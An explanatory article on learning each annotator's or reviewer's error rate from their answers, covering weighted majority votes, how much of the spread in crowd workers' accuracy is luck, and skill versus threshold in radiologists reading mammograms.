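# Learning how reliable an individual annotator or reviewer is while working with them

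## What is a per-person error rate, and why learn it rather than assume it?

A person's error rate, written p, is the probability that an answer from that person is wrong. Some systems learn from annotators, who supply labels, ratings or comparisons. Others send their output to reviewers, who approve, reject or correct it. In both cases, the designers have to decide how far to trust each answer. A common shortcut is to assume one error rate in advance and apply it to everybody. The alternative is to estimate each person's error rate from their own answers as the work goes on, and to change how the system uses that person as the estimate becomes more certain.

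For example, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital audit in which an AI agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence. High-confidence verdicts stand, and the rest go to a clinician. In practice, that means whichever clinician is on duty, since clinicians may be available only during scheduled shifts, as Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*.

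Suppose two clinicians work different shifts. The first is right on 90% of the cases she receives and the second on 70%. The agent has an 80% chance of being right on the current case. Handing a case to a human instead of letting the agent decide is called deferral, and the best rule is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the agent. The agent should therefore defer this case on the first clinician's shift and keep it on the second's. A system that assumes both clinicians are right 90% of the time will defer on both shifts, and on the second it will replace an answer that is 80% likely to be right with one that is 70% likely. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state the deferral rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* and note that most earlier work on deferral assumes that the expert's reliability is fixed.

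### One number, two numbers or a table

If a person's error rate is p, their accuracy is 1 − p. Much of the mathematics instead uses reliability, θ = 1 − 2p, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses on a two-way question, and −1 for someone who is always wrong. A clinician who is right 90% of the time has p = 0.1 and θ = 0.8.

A single error rate hides the kind of error, though. A reviewer can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and the two rates can be far apart. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed pairs of photographs to 801 untrained volunteers and asked whether both showed the same person. The different-person pairs were ones that commercial face-recognition algorithms had wrongly scored as matches. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of these false matches when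 the pairs came from the loosest security setting and 21% when they came from the strictest. They rejected about 33% of the true matches. (Each volunteer saw nine different-person pairs and only three same-person pairs, which may have tilted them towards answering "different".)

If those rates are right and 10 of 1,000 matches at the strict setting are false, reviewers would catch about 8 of the false matches but also reject about 327 of the 990 true ones, for an overall error rate of 33%. If half the matches were false, the same reviewers would have an overall error rate of 27%. A single overall rate therefore doesn't transfer from one mix of cases to another, though separate rates for false and true matches might.

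When there are more than two possible answers, a confusion matrix fully describes a person's errors. This table gives, for each true class, how often the person answers with each class. The hospital audit has four possible verdicts, so a clinician's table has sixteen entries, twelve of them free to vary. That is a lot to learn about one person, so the usual simplification is the "one-coin" model, which assumes that a person is right with probability 1 − p whatever the true class and spreads their errors evenly over the wrong answers. The model describes people with a systematic bias only crudely, but *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) shows that it needs far fewer items to estimate.

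### The weighting rule

Error rates have their clearest use when several people answer the same question. Assume a yes-or-no question, people who err independently of one another, and a truth that is equally likely to be yes or no. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the optimal rule, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. It is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

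w = ln((1 − p) / p).

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, write the same weight as ln((1 + θ) / (1 − θ)).

Someone with error rate p answers "yes" with probability 1 − p when the truth is yes, and with probability p when it is no. Their "yes" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by (1 − p)/p. When answers are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms can be added. Each answer then has a weight of log((1 − p)/p), and the side with the larger total is more likely to be correct. Someone who guesses at random gets weight zero, and someone who is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight. A person who is wrong on 90% of questions is therefore as useful as one who is right on 90%, provided their error rate is known.

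Now take three people who are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time. An equal vote is right when at least two of them are:

- All three are right with probability 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.342.
- The first and exactly one other are right with probability 0.95 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.456.
- Only the two weaker people are right with probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018.

That adds up to 81.6%. The optimal weights are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the first person and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each of the others. The two weaker people's weights sum to only 0.81, so they can't outvote the first, and the group is right 95% of the time. Assuming that all three are equally good lowers the group's accuracy by 13 percentage points. Eight people at 60% would all have to agree to overrule the one at 95%, and a simple majority vote would need roughly 65 such people to match her accuracy.

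Berend and Kontorovich also show that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (½ − p) × w over everyone who votes. A person with 95% accuracy adds 1.32 to Φ and a person with 60% accuracy adds 0.04, so a weak voter barely changes the bound.

In a review queue, it isn't safe to assume that both answers are equally likely at the start or that reviewers make errors independently. Unequal starting odds are easy to correct for by adding their logarithm to the vote. For example, if 5% of outputs contain a problem, the starting weight against a problem is 2.94, which is also the weight of a reviewer who is right 95% of the time. When that reviewer flags an output, the chance of a real problem is therefore only 50%. Errors that reviewers share are harder to correct for. Two clinicians who learned the same mistaken guideline will make the same mistakes,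 and the formula will count one piece of evidence twice.

The rule also works when a person has a different error rate for each kind of mistake. Each answer then has its own weight, which is the log of how many times likelier the person is to give that answer when it is true than when it is false. For the face-matching volunteers at the loosest setting, "same person" has a weight of ln(0.67/0.085) = 2.06 and "different people" has a weight of ln(0.915/0.33) = 1.02. Their "same person" answers should therefore count about twice as much as their "different people" answers, whereas a single error rate would give both the same weight.

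### What a wrong assumption does

In the hospital audit, Chatrath and colleagues did not have clinicians review the cases that the agents handed over. They assumed a success rate for that review, which makes their paper a convenient place to see what such an assumption controls. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of verdicts that stand without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the probability that a human reviewer resolves a case correctly. Their main analysis sets h to 0.9. Since the unreviewed verdicts were always less accurate than that, no policy could get above 90% reliability, however it set the confidence threshold.

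They then repeated the exercise for five values of h, each time testing all 496 combinations of 16 AI systems and 31 reliability targets. The agents' answers stayed the same throughout.

| Assumed success of human review | Average share of cases sent to review | Highest target reached without reviewing every case |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | at least 85% |
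| 95% | 44.6% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | at least 85% |

(The targets stop at 85%, so the last three entries in the right-hand column are floors.)

Lowering the assumption from 90% to 80% adds 23 percentage points to the review burden. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies save no review work because they send every case to a clinician.

The table shows what happens when planners change their assumption, but keeping a wrong assumption is more worrying. Assuming reviewers succeed 90% of the time (h = 0.9) and targeting 76% reliability, the policy for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sends 39.2% of cases to review. It passes the paper's statistical test only if reviewers actually succeed at least 80.5% of the time. If they succeed 80% of the time, the policy narrowly fails the test, and a policy designed for such reviewers would have sent them 68.8% of cases. If they succeed 70% of the time, the formula gives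 the original policy a reliability of about 75%, below the target. The policy for GPT-5.6-Luna has almost no slack, since it needs reviewers who succeed at least 89% of the time.

The cases that reach a reviewer are the ones on which the agent was least confident, so they may well be harder than average, and a clinician's accuracy on ordinary cases could overstate h. Chatrath and colleagues also warn that h can change with the routing policy.

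A rough guess at a person's error rate is sometimes good enough. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviewers who check US food-assistance payments before the money goes out. The simulation assumes that a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors that an AI system has flagged, but has a 50% chance of success when searching part of a case unaided. Combining AI flags with statistical risk scores cost less than using risk scores alone, and this held in most jurisdictions under higher and lower rates of human success. The human error rate matters much more when the goal is to guarantee a level of reliability, as in the hospital, than when it is to find the less costly of two strategies.

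### How a system finds out

The direct way to measure someone's error rate is to ask them gold questions, which are questions with known right answers. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the usual practice of mixing gold questions in with ordinary ones so that people cannot spot them. In the hospital, these could be old audits with settled verdicts. Where no settled answers exist, the system can give the same item to several people, infer a consensus label from their answers, and score each person against it. This approach goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979.

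Measuring a person's error rate takes people's time and sometimes makes present results worse. In the setting that Dang and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only for the option it chose. If it never sends a case to the second clinician, it can't detect that she has become the better of the two. So in a small share of cases, called the exploration rate, their algorithm picks at random among the model's possible answers and the available experts. Exploration in general means using a person partly to learn how reliable they are.

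Regret is the total extra loss a system incurs compared with one that knew everyone's reliability from the start. If a system sends 100 cases to a reviewer who is right 70% of the time before it finds out that a colleague on the same shift is right 90% of the time, its expected regret is 20 extra mistakes. A good learning method keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of cases, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

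### When learning pays

Whether learning each person's error rate is worth the effort depends on how much the rates differ between people, how many answers each person will give, and how soon the correct answers become available.

Weighting people's votes by accuracy helps only if their accuracies differ. The three people in the voting example have an average accuracy of 71.7%. If each had been right exactly 71.7% of the time, an equal vote would have been right 80.5% of the time, and no choice of weights could have improved on it. The gain from about 80% to 95% comes entirely from the differences in their accuracy. A system that has to meet a reliability target still needs to measure the error rate of a uniform group, but one number for the whole group is enough. Real groups, whether of crowd workers or specialists, are seldom that uniform.

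Early estimates of a person's error rate are poor, so learning it pays off only after they have answered enough questions. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 1 in 13 chance of getting the first five questions all right. Putting the observed error rate of zero into the weighting formula gives that person infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that when error rates have to be estimated from data, no voting rule is best for every possible set of true rates. One option is to start from a prior, a belief about a new person's error rate before they answer anything, and update it as answers come in. For an annotator who labels twenty images and leaves, the estimate will depend mostly on the prior. Learning the error rate is much more worthwhile for a clinician who reviews thousands of cases.

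The third quantity is the easiest to overlook. In the face-matching study, the researchers knew who was in every photograph, so they could have scored each volunteer immediately. Errors in food-assistance payments are harder to find. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, re-examine their files and interview people again. They find a reviewer's errors only in the sampled cases, after the money has been paid.

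## How widely do crowd workers differ in accuracy?

Most public measurements of crowd workers come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that ran from 2005 to 2026. Companies and researchers posted small tasks, and anonymous workers were paid small amounts to do as many or as few as they liked. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether these workers could replace experts in labelling text. In one task, workers read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". Ten workers judged each of 800 pairs. Measured against existing expert labels, the accuracy of the 164 individual workers ranged from roughly 40% to 100%.

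The ends of that range are less extreme than they look, because many workers did only the minimum of 20 pairs. A worker who guesses gets 8 or fewer out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a worker was worse than chance. But a worker who is right 80% of the time would score that low only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the lowest scores very probably belong to people who were close to guessing. At the top, a worker who is right 85% of the time has a 4% chance of a perfect score on 20 pairs.

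Luck doesn't explain all of the differences. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's confusion matrix from 95% of the items and used it to weight that worker's answers on the remaining 5%, repeating this until they had covered every item. Averaged over groups of two to ten workers per item, the weighted vote beat a simple majority by 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task. It gained 3.4 points on another task, in which workers decided which of two events came first. Weights that reflected only luck wouldn't have helped on new items. (Some of the gain may come from correcting workers who lean towards one answer, rather than from trusting the accurate ones more.)

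The gain can be much larger on a hard task. Raykar and Yu, in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourcing*, reanalysed data in which 39 workers judged whether each of the same 108 photographs showed an Indigo Bunting or a Blue Grosbeak, two similar blue birds. A majority vote was right on only 76% of the photographs. A method that estimates each worker's error rates and drops those who seem to answer at random was right on 91%. On the sentence and event tasks, a majority vote of ten workers was already right 92% and 94% of the time, and the same method added at most one percentage point.

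Average accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, collected 40 answers from each of 67 Mechanical Turk workers, who sorted pictures into categories. Average accuracy was 76% on a set with broad, easily distinguished categories and 43% on 19 categories of dog. Random clicking would give about 5% on the dogs, so most of these workers were clearly trying. They also confused some categories much more often than others. A worker's error rate on one task is therefore a poor predictor of their error rate on another.

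### How much of the spread is luck?

Even if all workers had the same error rate, their scores would differ by chance, because each answers a limited number of questions. Suppose everyone is wrong 10% of the time and answers 20 questions. About 12% of them will get everything right, and about 13% will make four or more mistakes, an observed error rate of at least 20%. If a manager paid bonuses for perfect scores and dismissed anyone with four or more mistakes, those decisions would depend only on chance.

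The spread in observed error rates therefore combines real differences with chance:

observed variance ≈ true variance + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the average error rate and n is the number of answers per worker. The last term is the variance of the observed error rate of someone who gives n independent answers and gets each one wrong with probability p.

Now suppose that the average error rate is 10%, each worker has given 20 answers, and the observed error rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The observed variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. Chance contributes 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045. That leaves 0.0019 for real differences, and its square root is 0.044. The true standard deviation is thus about 4.4 points, little more than half of the observed one, and luck accounts for 70% of the observed variance. (Workers' own error rates vary around the average, so the formula slightly overstates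 the part due to luck. The exact calculation divides the remaining 0.0019 by 1 − 1/n, which gives 4.5 points.)

This correction changes how many bad workers a designer should expect. If error rates follow a bell curve around 10%, about 11% of workers have error rates above 20% when the standard deviation is 8 points, but only about 1% do when it is 4.4 points. The corrected figure is also the right one for a prior on new workers.

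Public datasets differ greatly in how much luck affects workers' measured accuracy. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2013) used three datasets. In one, 19 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether pairs of sports photographs showed the same athlete. In another, called Schools of Thought, 402 workers answered yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a picture showed the sky or was beautiful. In the third, students in an online course at Stanford graded assignments that staff had also graded. In a much larger dataset, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers sorted small pictures into ten categories such as airplane and frog.

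The last column of the table gives the standard deviation that luck alone would produce if everyone on the task had an error rate of 10%.

| Task | Workers | Answers per worker | Source of truth | Spread from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (Snow and colleagues) | 164 | 20 (median) | Expert labels | 6.7 points |
| Which event came first? (Snow and colleagues) | 76 | 16 (median) | Expert labels | 7.5 points |
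| Which of two birds? (Raykar and Yu) | 39 | 108 | Known species | 2.9 points |
| Dogs and other image categories (Liao and colleagues) | 67 | 40 | Existing dataset labels | 4.7 points |
| Same athlete? (Joglekar and colleagues) | 19 | 48 | Known in advance | 4.3 points |
| Schools of Thought (Joglekar and colleagues) | 402 | 60 | Majority answer | 3.9 points |
| Pass or fail an assignment (Joglekar and colleagues) | Students on one course | 388 | Staff grades | 1.5 points |
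| Ten picture categories (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*) | 2,571 | 200 | Existing dataset labels | 2.1 points |

A standard deviation of 8 points in observed error rates would almost entirely reflect real differences in accuracy on the student grading task, but could be mostly luck on the sentence and event tasks.

Using the average number of answers per worker can understate how much spread comes from luck. On the event task the average was 61, but by Raykar and Yu's counts, 37 of the 76 workers gave only ten answers each, while six gave more than half of the 4,620 total. The luck term depends on the average of 1/n, so the workers with ten answers account for most of it. Luck therefore adds as much spread as if everyone had answered about 16 questions. At a 10% error rate that is 7.4 points, compared with the 3.8 points the formula gives for an average of 61.

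A standard deviation calculated from only a few workers is also imprecise. If the observed standard deviation of 8 points in the worked example came from 19 workers, its standard error would be about 1.3 points. Lowering the observed figure by one standard error would reduce the estimate of the true spread to zero, and raising it by one would increase the estimate to about 6.5 points. With 164 workers, the estimate would range from about 3.5 to 5 points.

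Simulations based on workers' observed accuracies can count luck twice. In *SQUARE*, Sheshadri and Lease compared methods for combining answers on ten public datasets, and also made artificial versions with more or fewer mistakes. They drew each simulated worker's accuracy from a bell curve whose variance matched that of the observed accuracies, then generated the worker's answers at random. The observed variance already included luck, and generating the answers added it again. In the worked example, this procedure would raise the standard deviation of workers' scores from 8 points to about 10. Methods that weight workers by accuracy would probably look somewhat better on such data than they should, because the simulated workers' true accuracies vary more than those of the real workers.

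Mistakes in the answer key usually make workers look more alike in reliability than they are. If the key is wrong on a share e of yes-or-no questions, and these mistakes are unrelated to the workers' own, a worker with reliability θ will appear to have reliability θ(1 − 2e). A key that is wrong on 5% of questions makes a perfect worker look 95% accurate and shrinks every difference in reliability by a tenth. Expert labels do contain such mistakes. In a task about the meanings of the word "president", Snow and colleagues found that the experts' key had marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and that nine out of ten workers had disagreed with the key.

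Schools of Thought has no independent answer key. Joglekar and colleagues instead took the majority answer as correct. That is probably fine when workers judge whether a picture shows a building, but when they judge whether it is beautiful, a worker with unusual taste gets a high error rate without having made a mistake.

### Guessing and honest mistakes

A worker who clicks at random will have about the same error rate as one who studies every bird photograph but can't tell the species apart, and it's hard to know from the answers which worker is which. The difference matters to whoever runs the project, because training or an easier task might help the careful worker, while the random clicker needs a reason to pay attention.

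Raykar and Yu define a spammer as someone whose answers don't depend on the truth. Their score for a worker on yes-or-no questions is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, plus the probability of answering no when the truth is no, minus 1. When both kinds of error are equally common, this score equals the reliability θ. The score is zero for someone who flips a coin and for someone who always clicks "no". Accuracy alone can fail to identify the second worker as a spammer. If 90% of the true answers are "no", that worker is right 90% of the time.

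Their method flagged 40 of 447 annotators across six datasets, or 9%, but the share varied widely:

| Task | Annotators flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two birds? | 11 of 39 | 28% |
| Do two definitions give the same meaning of a word? | 12 of 97 | 12% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 12 of 164 | 7% |
| Which event came first? | 3 of 76 | 4% |
| Is this news good or bad for the economy? | 1 of 33 | 3% |
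| Is this headline positive or negative? | 1 of 38 | 3% |

Many of the 11 probably tried the bird task and couldn't do it, since it seems unlikely that it attracted four times as many cheats as the sentence task. The economic news task, whose annotators were volunteers, has a clearer case of an honest annotator with a poor score. Raykar and Yu ranked one man 29th of 33, and the researchers who collected the data remembered him arguing at length about what the question meant and changing his approach at least once.

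The share of workers who guess can also be very different from the share of answers that are guesses. On the event task, three people answered nearly all of the 462 questions but ranked 44th, 45th and 46th out of 76 workers. Several people who had given only ten answers ranked above them, even though the ranking favours long records. The three workers' answers were therefore probably close to random, and they made up 29% of the data. Joglekar and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that people who work carelessly for money also do a lot of work.

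Attention checks test carelessness more directly. In the ten-category picture task, workers saw an obvious image after every 20 pictures, and the researchers removed anyone who got less than 75% of these right. Only 14 of 2,571 workers (0.5%) failed. With ten checks per person, someone who clicked at random throughout would almost never pass, but someone who did so half the time and was otherwise right would pass about one time in ten. The 0.5% therefore mostly reflects workers who paid almost no attention, and may miss others who were careless part of the time. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) also notes that the researchers designed the task to keep human error low, with no time limit and a fixed workload.

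*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons. It also compares several definitions of a spammer, some based on intent and others on random answers. Each definition removes a different set of people. The measured shares, from 0.5% to 28%, depend heavily on the definition, the task and the screening, so a designer shouldn't assume that any of them applies to a new project.

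*A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), which draws on a commercial labelling platform, found that workers' abilities also changed over time. Two workers' records may therefore differ partly because they worked in different periods.

### AI help and the end of Mechanical Turk

Nobody can now repeat the older measurements with the same pool of workers, because Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reported that the marketplace would stop accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that it closed permanently on September 30. The closure also cut Mechanical Turk workers off from Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth, which companies used for labelling, and Augmented AI, which they used for human review of model output.

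In 2021, Liao and colleagues described a growing trend among large companies of employing a stable group of trained labellers. Accuracy should be distributed differently in these groups. Each person gives many more answers, so luck adds less to the observed spread. Training and selection probably also remove some of the worst performers, though the older Mechanical Turk data can't show how many.

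Some crowd workers had started using AI models before the marketplace closed. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then looked for signs of AI use in their keystrokes and text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Writing a summary takes much longer than clicking a label, so the temptation was unusually strong, and the share may well have been lower on a yes-or-no task. But models have improved a lot since then, and many can now read images as well as text.

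Fully automated respondents are harder to count because a good one's answers look like a careful person's. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The experiment tested surveys rather than labelling, and it didn't measure how many accounts run such software. Still, an attention check that removed 14 people in 2019 would probably let this kind of respondent through.

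Because of AI use, the older figures probably overstate how much today's workers guess and how widely their accuracy varies. A worker who would once have clicked at random can now copy a model's answer with little extra effort, and on an easy task that answer will usually be right. Copying also makes workers more alike. Suppose everyone in the worked example used the same model for a random half of their answers. The error rate on those answers would be the same for everyone, so the true standard deviation would fall by half, from 4.4 points to 2.2. With 20 answers each and an average error rate still near 10%, luck would make up about 90% of the observed variance, and the remaining differences between people would be very hard to detect.

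Copying a model's answers may make workers more accurate, but their answers are no longer independent. If six out of ten workers submit the same model's answer, the majority vote is that answer, including any mistakes. Those six will also match the consensus label, so scoring workers against the consensus will make the six look more reliable than they are.

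## How widely do experts and professional reviewers differ in accuracy?

Radiologists who read screening mammograms are among the most thoroughly measured experts. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US research network, links mammograms to cancer registries, so researchers can compare each reading with whether the woman received a cancer diagnosis within the following year. Two rates describe a reader. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags for more tests, and specificity is the share of cancer-free exams that the reader clears. BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* gives the spread of both rates for 2007 to 2013:

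| | Readers | Average cases per reader | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 104 | 70 cancers | 80.7% | 88.0% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 249 | 6,559 cancer-free exams | 82.6% | 89.7% | 94.1% |

A reader at the 10th percentile for specificity raises a false alarm on 17.4% of cancer-free exams, about three times the 5.9% of a reader at the 90th. Luck can't explain this. If the rates follow a bell curve, the percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, and with thousands of exams each, luck would produce only about 0.4. (Some of the rest may come from differences between the women each radiologist sees.)

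Luck explains much more of the variation in sensitivity, because cancer is rare. The percentiles imply a standard deviation of 5.1 points, but with 70 cancers per reader, luck alone would produce one of 4.0 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Luck therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the observed variance, and probably more, since some of these readers saw only 30 cancers.

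Many US clinics have moved to digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, reported that the middle half of readers had specificities between 90.5% and 93.9%, a range of 3.4 points, compared with 6.2 points in the older figures. Sensitivity seemed to vary more than before, with the middle half spanning 9.6 points instead of 5.9. But these readers averaged at most 41 cancers each, so chance alone would produce a range of about 7 points.

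Both sets of figures leave out radiologists who read few mammograms. Only 84 of the 525 radiologists in the newer data had read at least 1,000 tomosynthesis exams, and Lee and colleagues warn that the others may perform worse. BCSC's *Performance Measures*, a 2026 update, includes more readers. Of those measured, 94% exceeded an expert panel's minimum sensitivity of 75%, while 72% had a specificity within the recommended range of 88% to 95%.

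### Skill and threshold

A radiologist who raises many false alarms may be as skilled as one who raises few. Radiologists call a woman back when her mammogram makes them suspicious enough, and each radiologist has a different threshold for how much suspicion is enough. Skill is how well a radiologist's suspicion separates women with cancer from women without it. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers and raises more false alarms, but doesn't change the radiologist's skill.

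A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A reader's skill determines the curve, and their threshold determines their position on it.

Readings on a graded scale make it possible to trace such a curve. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms and put each into a standard category, from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy". The researchers counted "probably benign" and everything above it as positive. Their published counts also give the results for stricter cut-offs:

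| Lowest category counted as positive | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably benign | 84% | 36% | 33% |
| Needs more imaging | 74% | 16% | 18% |
| Suspicious | 56% | 7% | 12% |
| Highly suggestive of malignancy | 17% | 0.4% | 13% |

Each row applies a different threshold to the same people's judgments of the same images. Setting the threshold at "suspicious" gives the lowest overall error rate but misses 44% of the cancers.

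Now take two readers with equal skill. The standard model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve among cancer-free women and another bell curve, of the same width but shifted upwards, among women with cancer. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is written d′ and measures skill. If t is the threshold, measured from the cancer-free peak, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t), sensitivity = Φ(d′ − t),

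where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. BCSC's median sensitivity and specificity correspond to d′ = 2.44. Give both readers that skill, and set their thresholds so that their specificities match the 90th and 10th percentiles. If 60 of every 10,000 exams involve cancer, which is close to the actual rate, their results are:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
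| Specificity | 94.1% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity | 81.0% | 93.3% |
| Cancers missed per 10,000 exams | 11 | 4 |
| False alarms per 10,000 exams | 586 | 1,730 |
| Overall error rate | 6.0% | 17.3% |
| A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| A clear result divides the odds of cancer by | 5.0 | 12.4 |

The reader with the low threshold has almost three times the overall error rate of the other reader, but is exactly as skilled and finds seven more cancers. The two readers' sensitivities nearly match BCSC's 10th and 90th percentiles, so differences in threshold alone could in principle produce the whole published spread in both rates.

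To use someone's answers today, a system needs to learn that person's actual sensitivity and specificity, which depend on both skill and threshold. The last two rows of the table follow from those rates, and the logarithms of the values in those rows are the weights that the voting rule uses. A flag from the high-threshold reader is strong evidence of cancer, and a clear result from the low-threshold reader is strong evidence against it.

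Skill matters more when the system, or whoever runs it, can change the threshold. A manager who ranks reviewers by overall error rate might dismiss the low-threshold reader when asking her to flag fewer cases would have been enough. Asking reviewers for a graded judgment instead of a yes or no is better still, because the system can then set the threshold. Storing skill and threshold as separate estimates also helps, because new instructions can change a reviewer's threshold quickly, and the system would then have to relearn only the threshold.

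### Telling the two apart in practice

If readers differ mainly in their threshold for flagging a case, those who flag more cases should miss fewer. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found this pattern across 106,093 screens. Individual radiologists referred between 0.9% and 1.5% of women for further tests, and their sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. The correlation between referral rate and sensitivity was 0.75, so referral rates account for a little over half of the variance in sensitivity. But the significance level implies a sample of only about eight radiologists, so the true share could be very different.

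If one reader raises more false alarms than another and also misses more cancers, this points to a difference in skill, because moving the threshold along a shared curve cannot make a reader worse on both counts. For example, a third reader with d′ = 1.5 and the same 17.4% false-alarm rate as the low-threshold reader would catch only 71% of cancers. This reader would raise more false alarms and miss more cancers than the high-threshold reader.

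Radiologists seem to differ in how accurately they diagnose pneumonia. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists whose patients were assigned to them almost at random, so that each radiologist saw a similar mix. In an earlier version, *Selection with Skills*, Chan reported that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had more missed cases among the patients they cleared. According to a summary by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed diagnoses across more than 4 million potential cases.

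The researchers' explanation is that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than an unnecessary treatment. Less skilled radiologists are less sure which patients are ill, so they diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence to be safe, but they still miss more cases than skilled colleagues do. Forcing all of a hospital's radiologists to diagnose at the same rate would remove this precaution without making anyone more skilled.

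### Rare errors and disputed truth

Some forensic errors are so rare that even a large test can't rank examiners by how often they make them. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers had collected the prints themselves, so they knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once. But they declared only six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, and five examiners made all six. This suggests that examiners set a very high threshold for declaring a match, which is understandable when a false match could help to convict an innocent person.

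Those five examiners may be no worse than the rest. Each examiner made about 24 comparisons in which a false match was possible. If all 169 had the same low false-match rate, we would expect about six to make at least one false match, and five did. A clean record over 24 comparisons is also weak evidence of accuracy, since an examiner with a false-match rate of 10% would have about an 8% chance of one.

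Rare events cause the same trouble in breast screening. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) considers a radiologist who finds 4.4 cancers per 1,000 exams, the US median. This radiologist must read 2,770 mammograms before a 95% confidence interval rules out a detection rate below 2.4 per 1,000, the 10th percentile. That is more than the average US radiologist reads in a year, yet it includes only about 12 detected cancers. The equivalent check on how often a radiologist calls women back takes 120 mammograms. Of the four radiologists the study followed for three years, two fell below the detection benchmark in one of the years, but all four comfortably passed it when the years were combined.

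For breast biopsies, the harder problem is deciding the correct diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 US pathologists each diagnosed 60 cases from a set of 240, with one slide per case. Their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three specialists 75% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it.

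The panel members first diagnosed the slides separately, and their initial diagnoses matched the panel's final answer only about 90% of the time. A pathologist as good as a panel member could therefore expect an error rate of about 10%. Pathologists' measured error rates partly reflect how much they agree with the panel about where one category ends and the next begins.

Cancer registries provide a more independent but imperfect check. BCSC counts a cancer as missed if it is diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram, even if nobody could have seen it on the image. The reader's decision also affects which cancers are recorded. Flagging a slow-growing cancer leads to tests that find it, but if the reader clears the same woman and nobody finds the cancer for another two years, the exam may be counted as correct. Measured sensitivity is therefore somewhat higher than true sensitivity.

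### People who check AI output

Research on people who check the work of AI agents is much newer, and the samples are small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows a record of its steps.

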